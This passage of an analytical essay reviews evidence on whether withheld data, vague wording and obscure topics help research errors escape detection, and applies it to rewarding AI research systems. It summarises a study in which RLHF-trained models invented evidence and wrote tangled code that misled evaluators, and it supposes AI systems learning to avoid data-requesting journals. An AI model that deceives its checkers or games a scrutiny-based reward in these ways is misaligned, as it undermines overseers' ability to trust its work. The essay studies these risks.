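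Their next comparison covered 52,376 results in 4,017 psychology articles from *Frontiers in Psychology* and journals published by PLOS. PLOS began requiring open data in March 2014. Error rates then rose at both, from 13.1% to 16.2% at *Frontiers* and from 12.5% to 13.5% at PLOS. The rise at PLOS was statistically significantly slower (p = .014), which is the clearest result in the policy's favour. But the articles that came with data had slightly more errors than those without.

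Finally, they looked at *Psychological Science*, which began awarding badges for open data in 2014. According to a statistical model, articles with the badge had fewer errors than expected in 2014, but not in 2015 or 2016. But in the simple averages for the whole period, articles with the badge had more errors than those without.

Across three studies, Nuijten and colleagues found no consistent link between open data and consistency errors. They calculated that their samples were large enough to detect a reasonably strong effect, so any effect they missed is probably too small to matter much. This doesn't hold for decision errors, for which the 2011 result was most striking, because they were so rare that the team put little trust in its own tests.

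One exploratory finding fits the idea that authors withhold data because they fear exposure. Authors had published data for 8.6% of articles without decision errors, but for only 6.6% of articles that reported a p-value of .06 as significant. Seven of those 106 articles had published data, so the gap amounts to about two articles. Among all articles with decision errors, the pattern was reversed, and authors had published data for 10.3%.

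Publishing data with an article also differs from sending them to someone who asks. Authors who receive a request for reanalysis know that a particular person intends to check their work, so a request may deter those with something to hide more than a journal's general policy does. Statements that data are available may also be unreliable. Nuijten and colleagues could find no data for 134 of the 462 PLOS articles whose authors said that the data were available. Most of the 134 provided only summary tables or charts. A scoring program that searched for a data-availability statement would have counted all of them as open.

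### Repeating the 2011 study

Claesen and colleagues first asked Wicherts for the data behind the 2011 paper. He sent the data and the analysis code, and they obtained essentially the same results.

They then used a *multiverse analysis*, which repeats an analysis under every combination of several reasonable choices, to test how much those results depended on such choices. For consistency errors there were five choices with two options each, such as whether to adjust for the journal and whether to keep a paper that had since been retracted. Of the 32 resulting versions, 24 gave a statistically significant link between sharing and fewer errors. The method of estimating uncertainty mattered most. The link was significant in all 16 versions that used the 2011 paper's type of method, but in only eight of the 16 that used the more ordinary method.

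The link between withholding data and decision errors was significant in every analysis of whether a paper contained any such errors. When Claesen and colleagues counted the errors in each paper instead, the link was significant in only one of the three statistical tests they tried.

For new data, the team used an earlier project that had requested the data behind 394 papers published in 2012 and received it for 148. Statcheck found significant results of the right kind in 286 of the papers, 108 of which had shared data. The team checked every error Statcheck reported and removed 40 false alarms. About 6% of the results in the 286 papers (197 of 3,175) had consistency errors.

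This time, papers with shared data had an estimated 17% fewer consistency errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% fewer to 31% more, which includes no difference but excludes the 56% reduction found in 2011. Decision errors appeared in 14 of 178 papers without shared data and 7 of 108 with shared data (p = .82). A second multiverse analysis found a significant link between data sharing and consistency errors in only seven of 96 versions, and between data sharing and decision errors in none of 36.

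The table lists these results with the earlier ones. The first two rows show the share of papers with at least one decision error, and the other three show the average share of an article's results that have a consistency error.

| Study | Data available | Data not available |
|---|---|---|
| Wicherts and colleagues, papers from 2004 | 0 of 21 (0%) | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| Claesen and colleagues, papers from 2012 | 7 of 108 (6.5%) | 14 of 178 (7.9%) |
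| Nuijten and colleagues, decision-making journals | 10.7% | 8.8% |
| Nuijten and colleagues, PLOS and *Frontiers* | 13.7% | 12.9% |
| Nuijten and colleagues, *Psychological Science* | 12.0% | 9.6% |

The 2012 sample doesn't rule out a modest link. By a standard approximation, its counts are compatible with the odds of a decision error in papers without shared data being about half to about three times the odds in papers with shared data. Given these counts, a difference as large as the one in 2011 looks unlikely, at least for these journals.

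### Why the results might differ

The result depends heavily on how the statistics are extracted from the papers. When Claesen and colleagues reran the 2011 analysis using the statistics that statcheck extracted from the same 49 papers, the link with consistency errors changed direction. Papers with shared data had more errors, though not significantly more. The link with decision errors kept its direction but was weaker, with p = .14, or p = .27 when the program also checked for one-tailed tests (which look for an effect in only one direction).

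Statcheck had missed 436 of the 1,148 results, for example because they were in tables or in an unusual format. These omissions explain part of the change. On the 712 results that both methods had found, the hand-checked errors gave almost the original estimate, with a p-value of .054. But the errors that statcheck flagged in the same 712 results reversed the direction again, so the two methods must also have differed in which results they counted as errors.

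Wicherts and his co-authors classified 27 results, all from seven papers, differently from the program. In one paper, the program counted seven p-values printed as .000 as errors, and they did not. In two others, the program did not account for a statistical correction that explained 11 apparent errors, and in the remaining four it did not account for nine tests being one-tailed. The conclusion about consistency errors therefore depends on how one treats these seven papers.

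In most of these cases the human judgment was probably right, because a person can read the surrounding text. The reversal is therefore strong evidence that the 2011 finding is fragile, but only weak evidence against it. It doesn't explain the result from the 2012 papers, where the team had checked the errors Statcheck reported by hand. Statcheck could still have missed errors there, since it found no results to check in 81 of the 394 papers.

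The samples differ in other ways too. The later papers came out eight years after the earlier ones, in journals on subjects such as emotion, ageing and clinical psychology. By then psychologists had begun to worry about failed replications, which might have changed who shares data and why. The 2011 study also used the two journals with the highest sharing rates, while the later study didn't select journals by sharing rate. All seven significant versions in the second multiverse analysis adjusted for the journal, which may indicate that journals matter. Claesen and colleagues also consider sampling error, which is a serious possibility because the original result for decision errors came from seven papers.

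### What an editor finds with the data

The 2011 study and its successors do not test the detection hypothesis, because they count only errors that are visible in print. Medical journals provide better evidence. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) describes how he checked 526 clinical trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020, while he was one of its editors. He had the manuscript and its summary tables for every trial, and for some he also had a spreadsheet with each patient's measurements.

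He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with a spreadsheet (44%) and in 6 of the 373 without one (2%). By false data he means things like copied figures, impossible values, wrong calculations and repeated blocks of numbers, whether or not the authors knew. He called trials "zombies" if he thought their false data were bad enough to justify retraction, and he found 40 among the trials with spreadsheets and 3 among the rest.

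One trial shows how much a reader can miss. Carlisle edited the paper through five revisions, and the journal published it in March 2019 and asked for the spreadsheet the same month. The spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns, and he saw that segments of the data appeared several times only after he sorted the rows by age, height and weight. The double-counted patients in the arthritis paper would be equally hard to see in a table of averages.

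More sophisticated checks of the manuscript help only a little. In a properly randomised trial, the groups should differ at the start only by chance, so averages that are too similar or too different suggest a problem. Carlisle calculated how surprising each trial's starting figures were. Of the 73 trials in which he found false data, only 12 fell below the threshold of .01 that another journal had used to trigger an investigation.

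### Could selection explain the gap?

The 153 trials were not a random sample. Before March 2019, Carlisle asked for data only when something made him suspicious, such as odd averages, copied text or an author with a record of false data. He obtained 16 spreadsheets this way and found false data in eight. If all 153 had come from such requests, we could learn little about detection from the comparison, because he would have picked out the worst trials first.

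But the other 137 spreadsheets came after the journal began asking for data from every trial submitted from the countries that sent it the most manuscripts (China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey). False data turned up in 59 of these spreadsheets (43%), so suspicion about individual trials can't explain most of the gap. Differences between countries still might, because many of the trials without spreadsheets came from elsewhere.

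Comparing trials within the same countries removes much of that problem. The table uses Carlisle's counts for the five countries that submitted the most trials.

| China, South Korea, India, Japan and Egypt | Trials | With patient-level data | With false data found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2019 | 179 | 13 (7%) | 12 (7%) |
| After March 2019 | 115 | 99 (86%) | 44 (38%) |

Carlisle rarely saw spreadsheets for the earlier trials. If those trials contained false data as often as the later ones, he missed more than four-fifths of the affected trials. He may have missed even more, since he sometimes found false data only on a second or third look.

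The comparison still isn't an experiment. The mix of trials may have changed, and Carlisle may have searched harder as he found more. He says his experience with trials from China and Egypt may have made him more inclined to distrust the next one. He was also the only judge, knew where each trial came from, and calls his reliance on his own opinion the paper's most important problem. Only a very large bias, however, would produce a rise from 7% to 38%.

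Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the trials from after the policy change. The journal had patient-level data for 138 of them, because it also requested data from any trial it had provisionally accepted. All 35 trials in which Carlisle had found flaws serious enough for retraction were among the 138. If such flaws had been equally common and equally easy to detect in both groups, about 12 of the 35 would have been among the 71 trials without data. Bramley et al. relied on the original judgments without rechecking them, and say that the focus on particular countries probably raised the number of false trials found.

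They also looked for features that would identify the flawed trials without the data. The flawed trials had fewer authors on average. They came from single hospitals, but so did nearly all the sound ones. Their primary p-values and sample sizes were similar to those of the other trials. On a standard checklist for bias in clinical trials, they did no worse than trials with milder problems, and two of the 35 flawed trials received the best rating. A reader with only the paper would therefore have struggled to identify the flawed ones.

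The same figures give a small test of the carelessness hypothesis outside psychology. Ten of the 35 seriously flawed trials (29%) had a statement that their data were public or available on request, compared with 24 of the other 174 (14%). We would expect the opposite if careless or dishonest researchers openly declined to share. But these statements don't show who would actually have shared their data. The comparison also misses any seriously flawed trials for which journals had no data, because trials could be classified this way only after journals had seen their data.

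### What happens when an editor asks

Authors who expect trouble can also take their paper elsewhere. *No raw data, no science* (Miyakawa, 2020) reports on 180 manuscripts that Miyakawa handled as editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain*. He requested the raw data for 41 of them, such as complete images and the measurements for each sample, because the results looked "too beautiful to be true". For example, the error bars might be too short for such a small study, or the effect of a treatment improbably large.

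Researchers withdrew 21 of the 41 manuscripts without sending data and resubmitted the other 20. Miyakawa rejected 19 of those because the data were insufficient. Nine of the 19 came with only part of the data or none, and in seven the data didn't match the results in the manuscript. Only one of the 41 went on to review, and the journal published it.

Miyakawa suspects that some of the missing data never existed. He acknowledges that there could be more innocent reasons, such as the work of gathering files, wanting to get more papers out of the data, or preferring a journal that asked for less. He had also asked, in the same message, for exact p-values and statistical corrections. He requested data only for manuscripts that already looked suspicious and had no figures for the rest, so the results can't show whether authors who withhold data are more careless than others.

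His follow-up is more useful for the detection hypothesis. Fourteen of the 40 withdrawn or rejected manuscripts later appeared in other journals. Twelve of these were in journals that required or recommended sharing raw data with readers on request, so Miyakawa asked their authors for it. Ten didn't reply and one declined. The last sent data for one sample per condition, although the paper described six.

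The authors' silence looks bad, but it doesn't count as a flag, so under a survival reward each of the 14 papers would earn full credit unless someone refuted it another way. An AI system that could choose where to submit could also learn to avoid journals that ask for data.

Ordinary authors are much more likely to share data when asked. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) describes nine months in which *Anaesthesia* asked for patient-level data and code from the clinical trials it sent out for review, wherever they came from. Of the 68 trial teams in the final sample, 59 (87%) supplied data. Of the other nine, one cited ethical concerns, one would send data only if the journal accepted the paper, and one withdrew. Psychologists who wrote to authors after publication had success rates of only 27% and 38%. Authors waiting for an editor's decision have much more reason to reply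 than published authors do.

After the request, six of the 68 teams (9%) told the journal that they had found errors in their own manuscripts, which nobody had pointed out, and wanted to correct them. Bramley suggests that authors check their work when they expect scrutiny. If so, asking for data reduces errors as well as making them more likely to be detected. Any link between withholding and errors could then arise partly because authors who never expect to show their data have less reason to recheck them.

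That would be a version of the carelessness hypothesis in which secrecy leads to mistakes, and it doesn't require two different kinds of author. The evidence for it is weak. The letter doesn't describe the six teams' errors, and there was no comparison group of authors whom the journal hadn't asked, some of whom might have sent corrections anyway. Bramley also didn't check whether the data reproduced the published results. He judged that the files for 32 trials might allow it, but he lacked the resources to try. The journal received complete code for only 24.

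### What carelessness would add

The evidence that missing data make problems harder to detect is much stronger than the evidence that researchers who withhold data are careless. The first claim rests mainly on one editor's judgment at one journal, but he found a large difference, and there is a clear reason for it, since nobody can spot a repeated block of patients without seeing the spreadsheet. The one clear result linking withholding to carelessness came from a small sample and didn't reappear in a larger one. A moderate link remains possible, particularly for serious errors.

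Even if the 2011 estimate were right, researchers would still have an incentive to withhold data. Papers without shared data would have about 2.3 times as many errors as papers with it, but they would still attract fewer flags if withholding reduced the chance of detecting each error by a factor of more than 2.3. Carlisle's counts before and after the change in policy suggest that, for false data in clinical trials, this factor is more than five. The two figures concern different fields and different kinds of error, so the comparison is only rough.

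Carelessness matters more for which systems a developer ends up with after repeated selection. The earlier example assumed the carelessness hypothesis by comparing a careful, open system with a careless, opaque one. Suppose the developer instead starts with equal numbers of careful and open, careful and opaque, careless and open, and careless and opaque systems, with the same invented figures for error and detection.

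| | Survival rate | Share at the start | Share after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and open | 0.92 | 25% | 13% |
| Careful and opaque | 0.99 | 25% | 56% |
| Careless and open | 0.68 | 25% | under 0.1% |
| Careless and opaque | 0.96 | 25% | 31% |

Opaque systems' share of the population rises from 50% to 87%, but the average error rate falls from 25% to 19%. Selection favours opacity in both examples, but it makes the research less accurate only in the one where opaque systems are also more careless. A developer who knew only that its systems were releasing less data couldn't tell whether their work was getting worse.

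Psychologists had to use misreported p-values as a sign of error because they couldn't examine the data that authors had withheld. A developer could use the full-access audits described earlier to directly compare error rates in papers with and without released data.

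## Do vague claims and obscure topics escape correction?

An author who releases every file can still make errors hard to find. The author can word a claim so loosely that no result would contradict it, which makes it harder to check, or choose a topic that few competent people follow, so that fewer of them look for errors. Unlike a missing spreadsheet, neither choice leaves a visible gap in the paper.

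### What a claim rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific claim is more informative if it rules out more possible observations. Adding content to a claim also makes it less probable. If claim A implies claim B, then B is true whenever A is, so A can't be more probable than B.

Suppose an AI system tests a drug for high blood pressure and can word its finding in three ways. The last column shows how often each version would be right by chance if every average change from a 20-point fall to a 20-point rise were equally likely.

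| Wording | What would count against it | Chance that a guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| "A daily dose of 20 mg lowers blood pressure by 8 to 12 points after six weeks" | Any average change outside that range at that dose and time, including a fall of 3 points | 10% |
| "The drug lowers blood pressure" | No change or a rise, though the authors could blame a low dose or a short trial | At least 50% |
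| "The drug may influence blood pressure" | Nothing, since a rise is an influence and "may" allows for no change | 100% |

If a large trial at that dose finds a fall of about 3 points after six weeks, it refutes the exact claim and seems to support the other two, so the claim that gave readers the most information is the one that gets flagged.

Popper concluded that scientists should prefer bold claims and try hard to refute them. He denied that verified conclusions can establish theories even as "merely 'probable'", in a passage that *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)* (Yarkoni, 2020) quotes from a critic. A survival reward that ignores how claims are worded favours claims that were always likely to be true, rather than bold ones.

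Full-access audits remove any gain from hiding data, but they don't remove the gain from vague wording. A wrong claim stays wrong when its author hides the data, so hiding data lowers only the detection probability *d*. Looser wording can make the claim correct, and so can lower the error rate *e* as well. Suppose a system's exact claims are wrong 40% of the time, its claims about direction 10% of the time, and its "may influence" claims never. If full-access audits cover half of all claims, the survival rates are 0.80, 0.95 and 1. The system still does best by making "may influence" claims, because even an auditor with every log and patient record would have to pass them as correct.

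### Claims too loose to test

Many published claims may be vaguer than intended. In *Why most psychological research findings are not even wrong*, Scheel (2022) argues that most claims in the psychological literature are so underspecified that attempts to test them with data are bound to fail. Scheel points out that researchers who tried to assess psychology's replication crisis in detail had trouble working out what an article claimed and how its evidence was connected to the claim. Thefact that claims are unclear is left out when people describe the crisis, as they usually do, as the discovery that many published findings are false positives. If a claim is unclear, a failed replication may settle little, because the original researchers can reply that the new study tested something else.

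Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, notes that published psychology studies nearly always support their authors' hypotheses. He blames a bias towards positive findings. He also thinks the field has too few good theories, and describes a good theory as a highly specific guess that "lends itself to being wrong and revised". He cites a review in which only 15% of articles in one leading journal explicitly tested predictions derived from a theory.

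There is a reasonable case for loose concepts, at least early on. WAMC's *In defense of conceptually messy psychology* (2013), an essay that predates Scheel's paper, points out that psychologists could stipulate what "happiness" or "belief" means, but the definition might not be useful. They need research to find good definitions, and they have to begin that research with rough ones. Scheel's position is compatible with this, because she objects to testing loose ideas as if they were definite. According to the notes for a Stanford Psychology Podcast episode on her work, she wants researchers to spend more time on work that doesn't test hypotheses, so that later tests can be informative.

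Cautious wording can also be honest. If the blood-pressure trial had only 12 patients, "may influence" might be all the data supported, and a rule demanding exact figures would push the system to overclaim. A scorer would have to compare the wording with the strength of the evidence to tell caution from evasion.

Scheel's argument is about whether anyone can evaluate the claims. It doesn't show whether authors choose vague wording to avoid correction, or how much less often vague papers are flagged than precise ones.

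### The language of retracted papers

If authors use language to hide problems, papers with fabricated data might read differently from honest ones. Markowitz and Hancock tested this in *Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science* (2015), using 253 papers, mostly biomedical, retracted for fraudulent data. They matched each one with an unretracted paper from the same journal, usually from the same year and on a similar subject.

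They scored every paper on an obfuscation index. A paper scores higher if it has more jargon (words missing from a dictionary of common English), more causal terms such as "depend", or more abstract language, which they measured by how few articles, prepositions and quantifiers it uses. It scores lower if it is easier to read or has more positive words such as "support" and "worthwhile".

The fraudulent papers scored 1.17 on average and the unretracted ones −0.46, a gap of about 0.44 standard deviations. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen fraudulent paper would score higher than an unretracted one about 62% of the time. The difference is small in practice. The fraudulent papers averaged about 4,100 words, and Markowitz told Quartz in *Scientists commit fraud more often than you think* that they each had about 60 more jargon-like words than the unretracted ones. A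 statistical model based on the five measures classified 57% of papers correctly, but it wrongly labelled 46% of the unretracted ones as fraudulent.

Another 62 papers, retracted for reasons such as ethics violations or authorship disputes, averaged −0.86, so the gap doesn't just reflect something common to all retracted papers. Markowitz and Hancock think fraudulent authors write this way to make their claims harder to assess. In support, they note that the fraudulent papers had about 3.5 more references on average, which a sceptical reader would have to look up, and that papers with higher obfuscation scores tended to have more references.

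Writing in a second language could also explain part of the gap. First authors were based in Asia for 79 of the fraudulent papers but only 42 of the unretracted ones, so more of the fraudulent papers may have been written in the author's second language. Markowitz and Hancock found no significant sign that the gap varied between continents. But even if the gap were the same size on every continent, the different mix of authors could still account for part of the overall difference.

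The index also does not measure vagueness in Popper's sense. A methods section full of enzyme names scores high on jargon but may be exact, while "the drug may influence blood pressure" is short and easy to read but rules out almost nothing.

A bigger problem for this question is that the 253 fraudulent papers were all ones that journals had caught. Suppose there are 1,000 fraudulent papers, 900 of them written obscurely. If checkers catch 5% of the obscure papers and 20% of the clear ones, they catch 45 obscure papers and 20 clear ones, so 69% of the caught papers are obscure. Now suppose only 500 are obscure, and checkers catch 11% of those and 5% of the clear ones. They catch 55 obscure papers and 25 clear ones, so the share is again 69%. Obscure writing makes fraud harder to catch in the first case and easier in the second, but a researcher who studied only the caught papers would find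 the same share of obscure papers in both. To measure how much obscurity protects fraud, we would need to know how many fraudulent papers of each kind went uncaught.

The comparison group has a related weakness, because it may include undetected fraud. Markowitz and Hancock presume that the unretracted papers are genuine, partly because journals retract only about 0.007% of papers for fraud, a figure that leaves out undetected cases. According to *Addressing researcher fraud*, people who have investigated scientific fraud consistently believe that undetected cases far outnumber detected ones. Any fraud among the unretracted papers would probably have narrowed the measured gap between the two groups.

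The finding is also uncertain. Zubaly's undergraduate thesis compared matched fraudulent and genuine papers, 88 in total, and found no significant difference in obfuscation. However, if half of the papers were fraudulent, the thesis had only about an even chance of detecting a difference as large as the one originally reported.

### Papers about little-studied genes

The best-documented case of suspected use of obscure topics to avoid scrutiny comes from cancer research. A gene-knockdown experiment uses a short piece of RNA to reduce the activity of one gene in a cell, and compares the result with a control RNA that should match no human gene. Papers print these sequences as strings of letters, and nobody can tell by eye which gene a sequence matches, but readers can check with a free search tool.

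The Australian researcher Jennifer Byrne identified a gene called TPD52L2, which was then the subject of about one paper a year. Later, five papers on knocking it down appeared in less than a year, each about a different cancer, as Byrne, Grima and colleagues recount in *The Possibility of Systematic Research Fraud Targeting Under-Studied Human Genes* (2019). The papers had very similar figures in the same order. Four of the five misdescribed their RNA sequences, and in some cases the supposed control matched TPD52L2 itself. One sequence gave opposite results depending on whether it was labelled the treatment or the control.

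Searches for the same wrong sequences and for similar texts brought the number of suspicious papers to 48. Byrne and a colleague wrote to the journals, which had retracted 14 of the 48 by 2019.

Byrne and colleagues suspect that paper mills, businesses that sell data or whole manuscripts to researchers, produced many of these papers. A mill could pick a little-studied gene, write much the same paper for several cancers, and send each version to a different journal under different authors' names. Editors would struggle to find reviewers who knew the gene, so they might rely on people who could judge only whether the techniques looked standard. After publication, few readers would know enough to object. Mills would have many genes to choose from, since *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* puts the number of human genes available for such papers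 at about 40,000.

It is plausible that obscure topics escape correction, but the way these five papers were found is weak evidence against it. They stood out because normally only one paper a year was published on the gene. In a crowded field, five more would have been easy to miss. Even if an obscure topic has only one competent reader, that reader may notice everything published on it.

Byrne's group was able to test the idea with a later study, *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* (Park, West and colleagues, 2022). They used a program to screen more than 11,700 articles, then checked by hand the sequences in the articles it flagged. They found 712 articles with at least one wrong sequence. Some are almost certainly genuine research with honest mistakes. Others report results that the printed sequences should not have been able to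 produce.

The problem articles favoured well-studied genes, although the group had expected fabricated papers to favour little-studied ones. The main genes in these articles had a median of 167 papers in the PubMed database, compared with 31 for a randomly chosen gene. Park and colleagues suggest that editors and readers may be more interested in well-known genes, which would make a fabricated paper about one easier to publish and more likely to be cited.

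One weakness of that comparison is that honest researchers also prefer well-known genes. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that present-day papers mainly feature genes that had many publications before 2003. A random gene is therefore much more obscure than the gene in a random paper. The figures show that these errors aren't concentrated in little-studied genes, but they don't show whether fabricated papers are more or less likely than honest ones to concern such genes. Richardson et al. find that organised fraud targets some subfields more than others within the same field, but paper mills might choose a subfield for reasons other than obscurity, such as cheap methods or lenient journals.

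### Do more readers mean more flags?

Errors in the 712 articles were easy to confirm, since the sequences were in print and the search tool was free. But journals had retracted only 11 of the articles, and most of the retraction notices didn't mention the wrong sequences. Another eight articles had expressions of concern or corrections, for a total of 19, or 2.7%. Most of the 712 had been out for more than two years, and nearly all of those would have earned a two-year survival reward. The true detection rate for such errors is somewhat higher, because the team left out articles whose sequences had already been corrected.

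The articles did have readers. By March 2021 they had been cited 17,183 times in total, an average of 24 times each. Researchers can cite a paper without looking up any of its sequences, so even a well-cited paper may not have been checked by anyone competent to do so.

Deliberate scrutiny had a much larger effect. Journals had issued notices for 13 (17%) of the 75 problem articles in the group of single-gene knockdown papers, compared with 6 of roughly 640 (about 1%) across the other four groups. The difference is probably due to Byrne and her colleagues, who had already reported 31 of the 75 in earlier studies and had written to journals about papers of this kind. All the articles contained the same type of error, so the comparison partly controls for quality, but the papers Byrne's team reported first also looked suspiciously alike, which gave editors more reason to act.

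This is good evidence that attention matters, but it concerns experts who went looking for errors and complained. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary paper on a popular topic is more likely to be corrected than an equally flawed paper on an unpopular one. In *The Replication Crisis*, Gwern observes that retractions seem more common in prestigious journals, but adds that famous papers and journals also get more scrutiny. For the same reason, we can't use retraction counts to tell whether incremental work contains more undetected fraud, as Lacetera and Zirulia's model predicts.

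A better test would start from papers known to contain the same kind of error. The 712 articles are one such set, and a researcher could compare how often journals had flagged the much-cited and the little-cited ones. Differences between journals would still complicate the comparison, because a journal with many readers may also have editors who respond faster to complaints. For an AI system, full-access audits would make the test easier. A developer could take the claims the audits found to be wrong and count, for popular and obscure topics separately, how many had already been flagged by outside readers.

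Scientists also have good reasons to spread their attention unevenly. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* argues for concentrating replication on influential findings, especially implausible ones, because replicating every obscure experiment would take far more resources for less benefit. This seems sensible for human research. But if an AI system were rewarded for claims that survive scrutiny, it could learn from the same policy that its errors were least likely to be caught in obscure work.

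### Why neglected topics deserve work

Reducing the reward for topics with few readers would penalise some of the most useful research. Experiments that measure thousands of genes at once routinely link little-studied genes to disease, but *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* finds that researchers tend to drop these genes in favour of familiar ones when they report their results. Later studies that cite the experiments neglect them too. An AI system that studied the neglected genes could be doing the research most needed in the field.

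The same study also finds that papers on little-studied genes may collect more citations than others. The number of earlier papers on a topic therefore does not reliably predict how many people will read the next one, and a penalty based on that number could fall on the wrong papers.

### How the evidence compares with that for withheld data

The best evidence on withheld data comes from Carlisle, who found far more false data once he could see patient records. His study also covers errors that nobody had flagged, which is an advantage. The gene papers share it, since Park and colleagues found the wrong sequences themselves instead of relying on retractions. They are moderately strong evidence that errors survive when no expert looks for them. The evidence that choosing an obscure topic protects an author is weaker, because it is mainly a plausible argument and one screening study whose results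 went the other way.

The logical case that vagueness helps claims escape correction is stronger than the case for either of the other routes, but the measurements are weaker. A claim that rules out nothing can't be refuted, whatever the field. But Markowitz and Hancock studied dense prose in papers whose problems journals had already caught, and Scheel's argument doesn't include a measure of how often vague claims are flagged. It is largely unknown how much vague wording protects authors.

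Vagueness may also be the hardest of these problems to fix with more checking. An editor can ask for missing data, and a program can screen thousands of papers that nobody reads, but the program that Park and colleagues used worked only because the papers gave exact sequences. If they had said only that "a suitable control" was used, the program would have had nothing to look up. With AI models, researchers can at least test how a reward affects wording by changing the reward, keeping the task the same and measuring whether the models give less detail.

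## Does training against a checker make AI output harder to check?

Researchers can test this by training a language model to satisfy a checker and comparing its errors before and after.

### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, makes their errors harder to see. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. People sometimes approve answers that look right but are wrong, so this training may reward the model for making its answers look right.

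The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In question answering, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,700 words) and argued for its choice. In programming, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem. Problems had 34 tests on average.

For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. They trained one on people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, they didn't have enough human ratings, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They based this rule on a pilot study, which found that evaluators usually judged a program by running two or three simple tests. The rule agreed with human judgments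 (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the humans agreed with each other (0.63).

After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

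Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in question answering and by 14.3 points in programming, but correctness barely changed. The table shows the false positive rate, which here means the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. (A false flag is the opposite mistake.)

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training | Rise in points | Relative rise |
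|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 59% |
| Question answering, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 62% |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are in percentage points, and the relative increases are much larger. Wen and colleagues calculated the rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increases.

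In the survival formula, the error rate *e* stayed about the same and the detection probability *d* fell. Evaluators withheld approval from 70% of the wrong programs before training and 52% afterwards. These figures slightly overstate detection because they count "unsure" answers as withheld approval.

The change didn't happen because the evaluators put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model. On programs from the trained model, they spent a little longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

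### What changed in the text and the code

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented quotations were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the model argued consistently for one answer, and its fallacies were subtler. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

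The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (small named blocks that each do one job) and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which these programs often passed. In one pair of wrong programs, the original model's version passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's version passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

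The model never saw the evaluators' tests during training, but it had learned to pass simple tests, which are the kind evaluators tend to write. Similarly, a system rewarded for passing a journal's routine checks could learn to pass them without becoming more accurate in areas they don't cover.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the model only for being correct. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the other rewards. In question answering, this was partly because the model had no incentive to improve its explanations, so its explanations left evaluators unsure. The control supports the case for full-access audits because the model could not raise its reward by persuading anyone.

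### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems they found in this experiment's code while trying to build on it. During training, the question-answering model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument.

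Under these conditions the model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so better-sounding arguments were almost the only way to raise the score. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the general-preference version with a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passages, and prompted the model to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

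This is strong evidence that the original question-answering result depends on its set-up. Chandna and colleagues blame the shortened passages for the original model's behaviour, but when they gave the newer model the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as the reward rose. So the choice of model or the prompting must also have mattered. The researchers also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. The model that reached 72% accuracy still made errors, and nobody measured whether these had become harder to spot.

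The programming result has held up better. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from Wen's team, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. They don't dispute the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

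Wen's team reply that the set-up is realistic because many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and because hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. This is an unconvincing description of how leading developers train chatbots, and the paper didn't mention either restriction. It is a much more plausible description of scientific readers. A reader of the arthritis paper who can't get the patient records is in the same position as a reward model that can't see the passage.

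The experiment and its critique are therefore more compatible than the dispute suggests. Training produced more persuasive errors when the checker couldn't see the source and the model couldn't find the answer, but it produced more correct answers when both had the source. An AI research system usually has its own data, so it would be more likely to be right than Wen's model was, but its checkers might still lack access to that data.

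### Scoring long answers by their share of true claims

Some rewards are based on fact-checking rather than approval. To score a long answer for *precision*, a program splits it into claims, searches for evidence on each, and calculates the share that the evidence supports. An answer with 18 of its 20 claims supported scores 90%, while an answer with only three claims, all supported, scores 100% even though it gives the reader 15 fewer supported claims.

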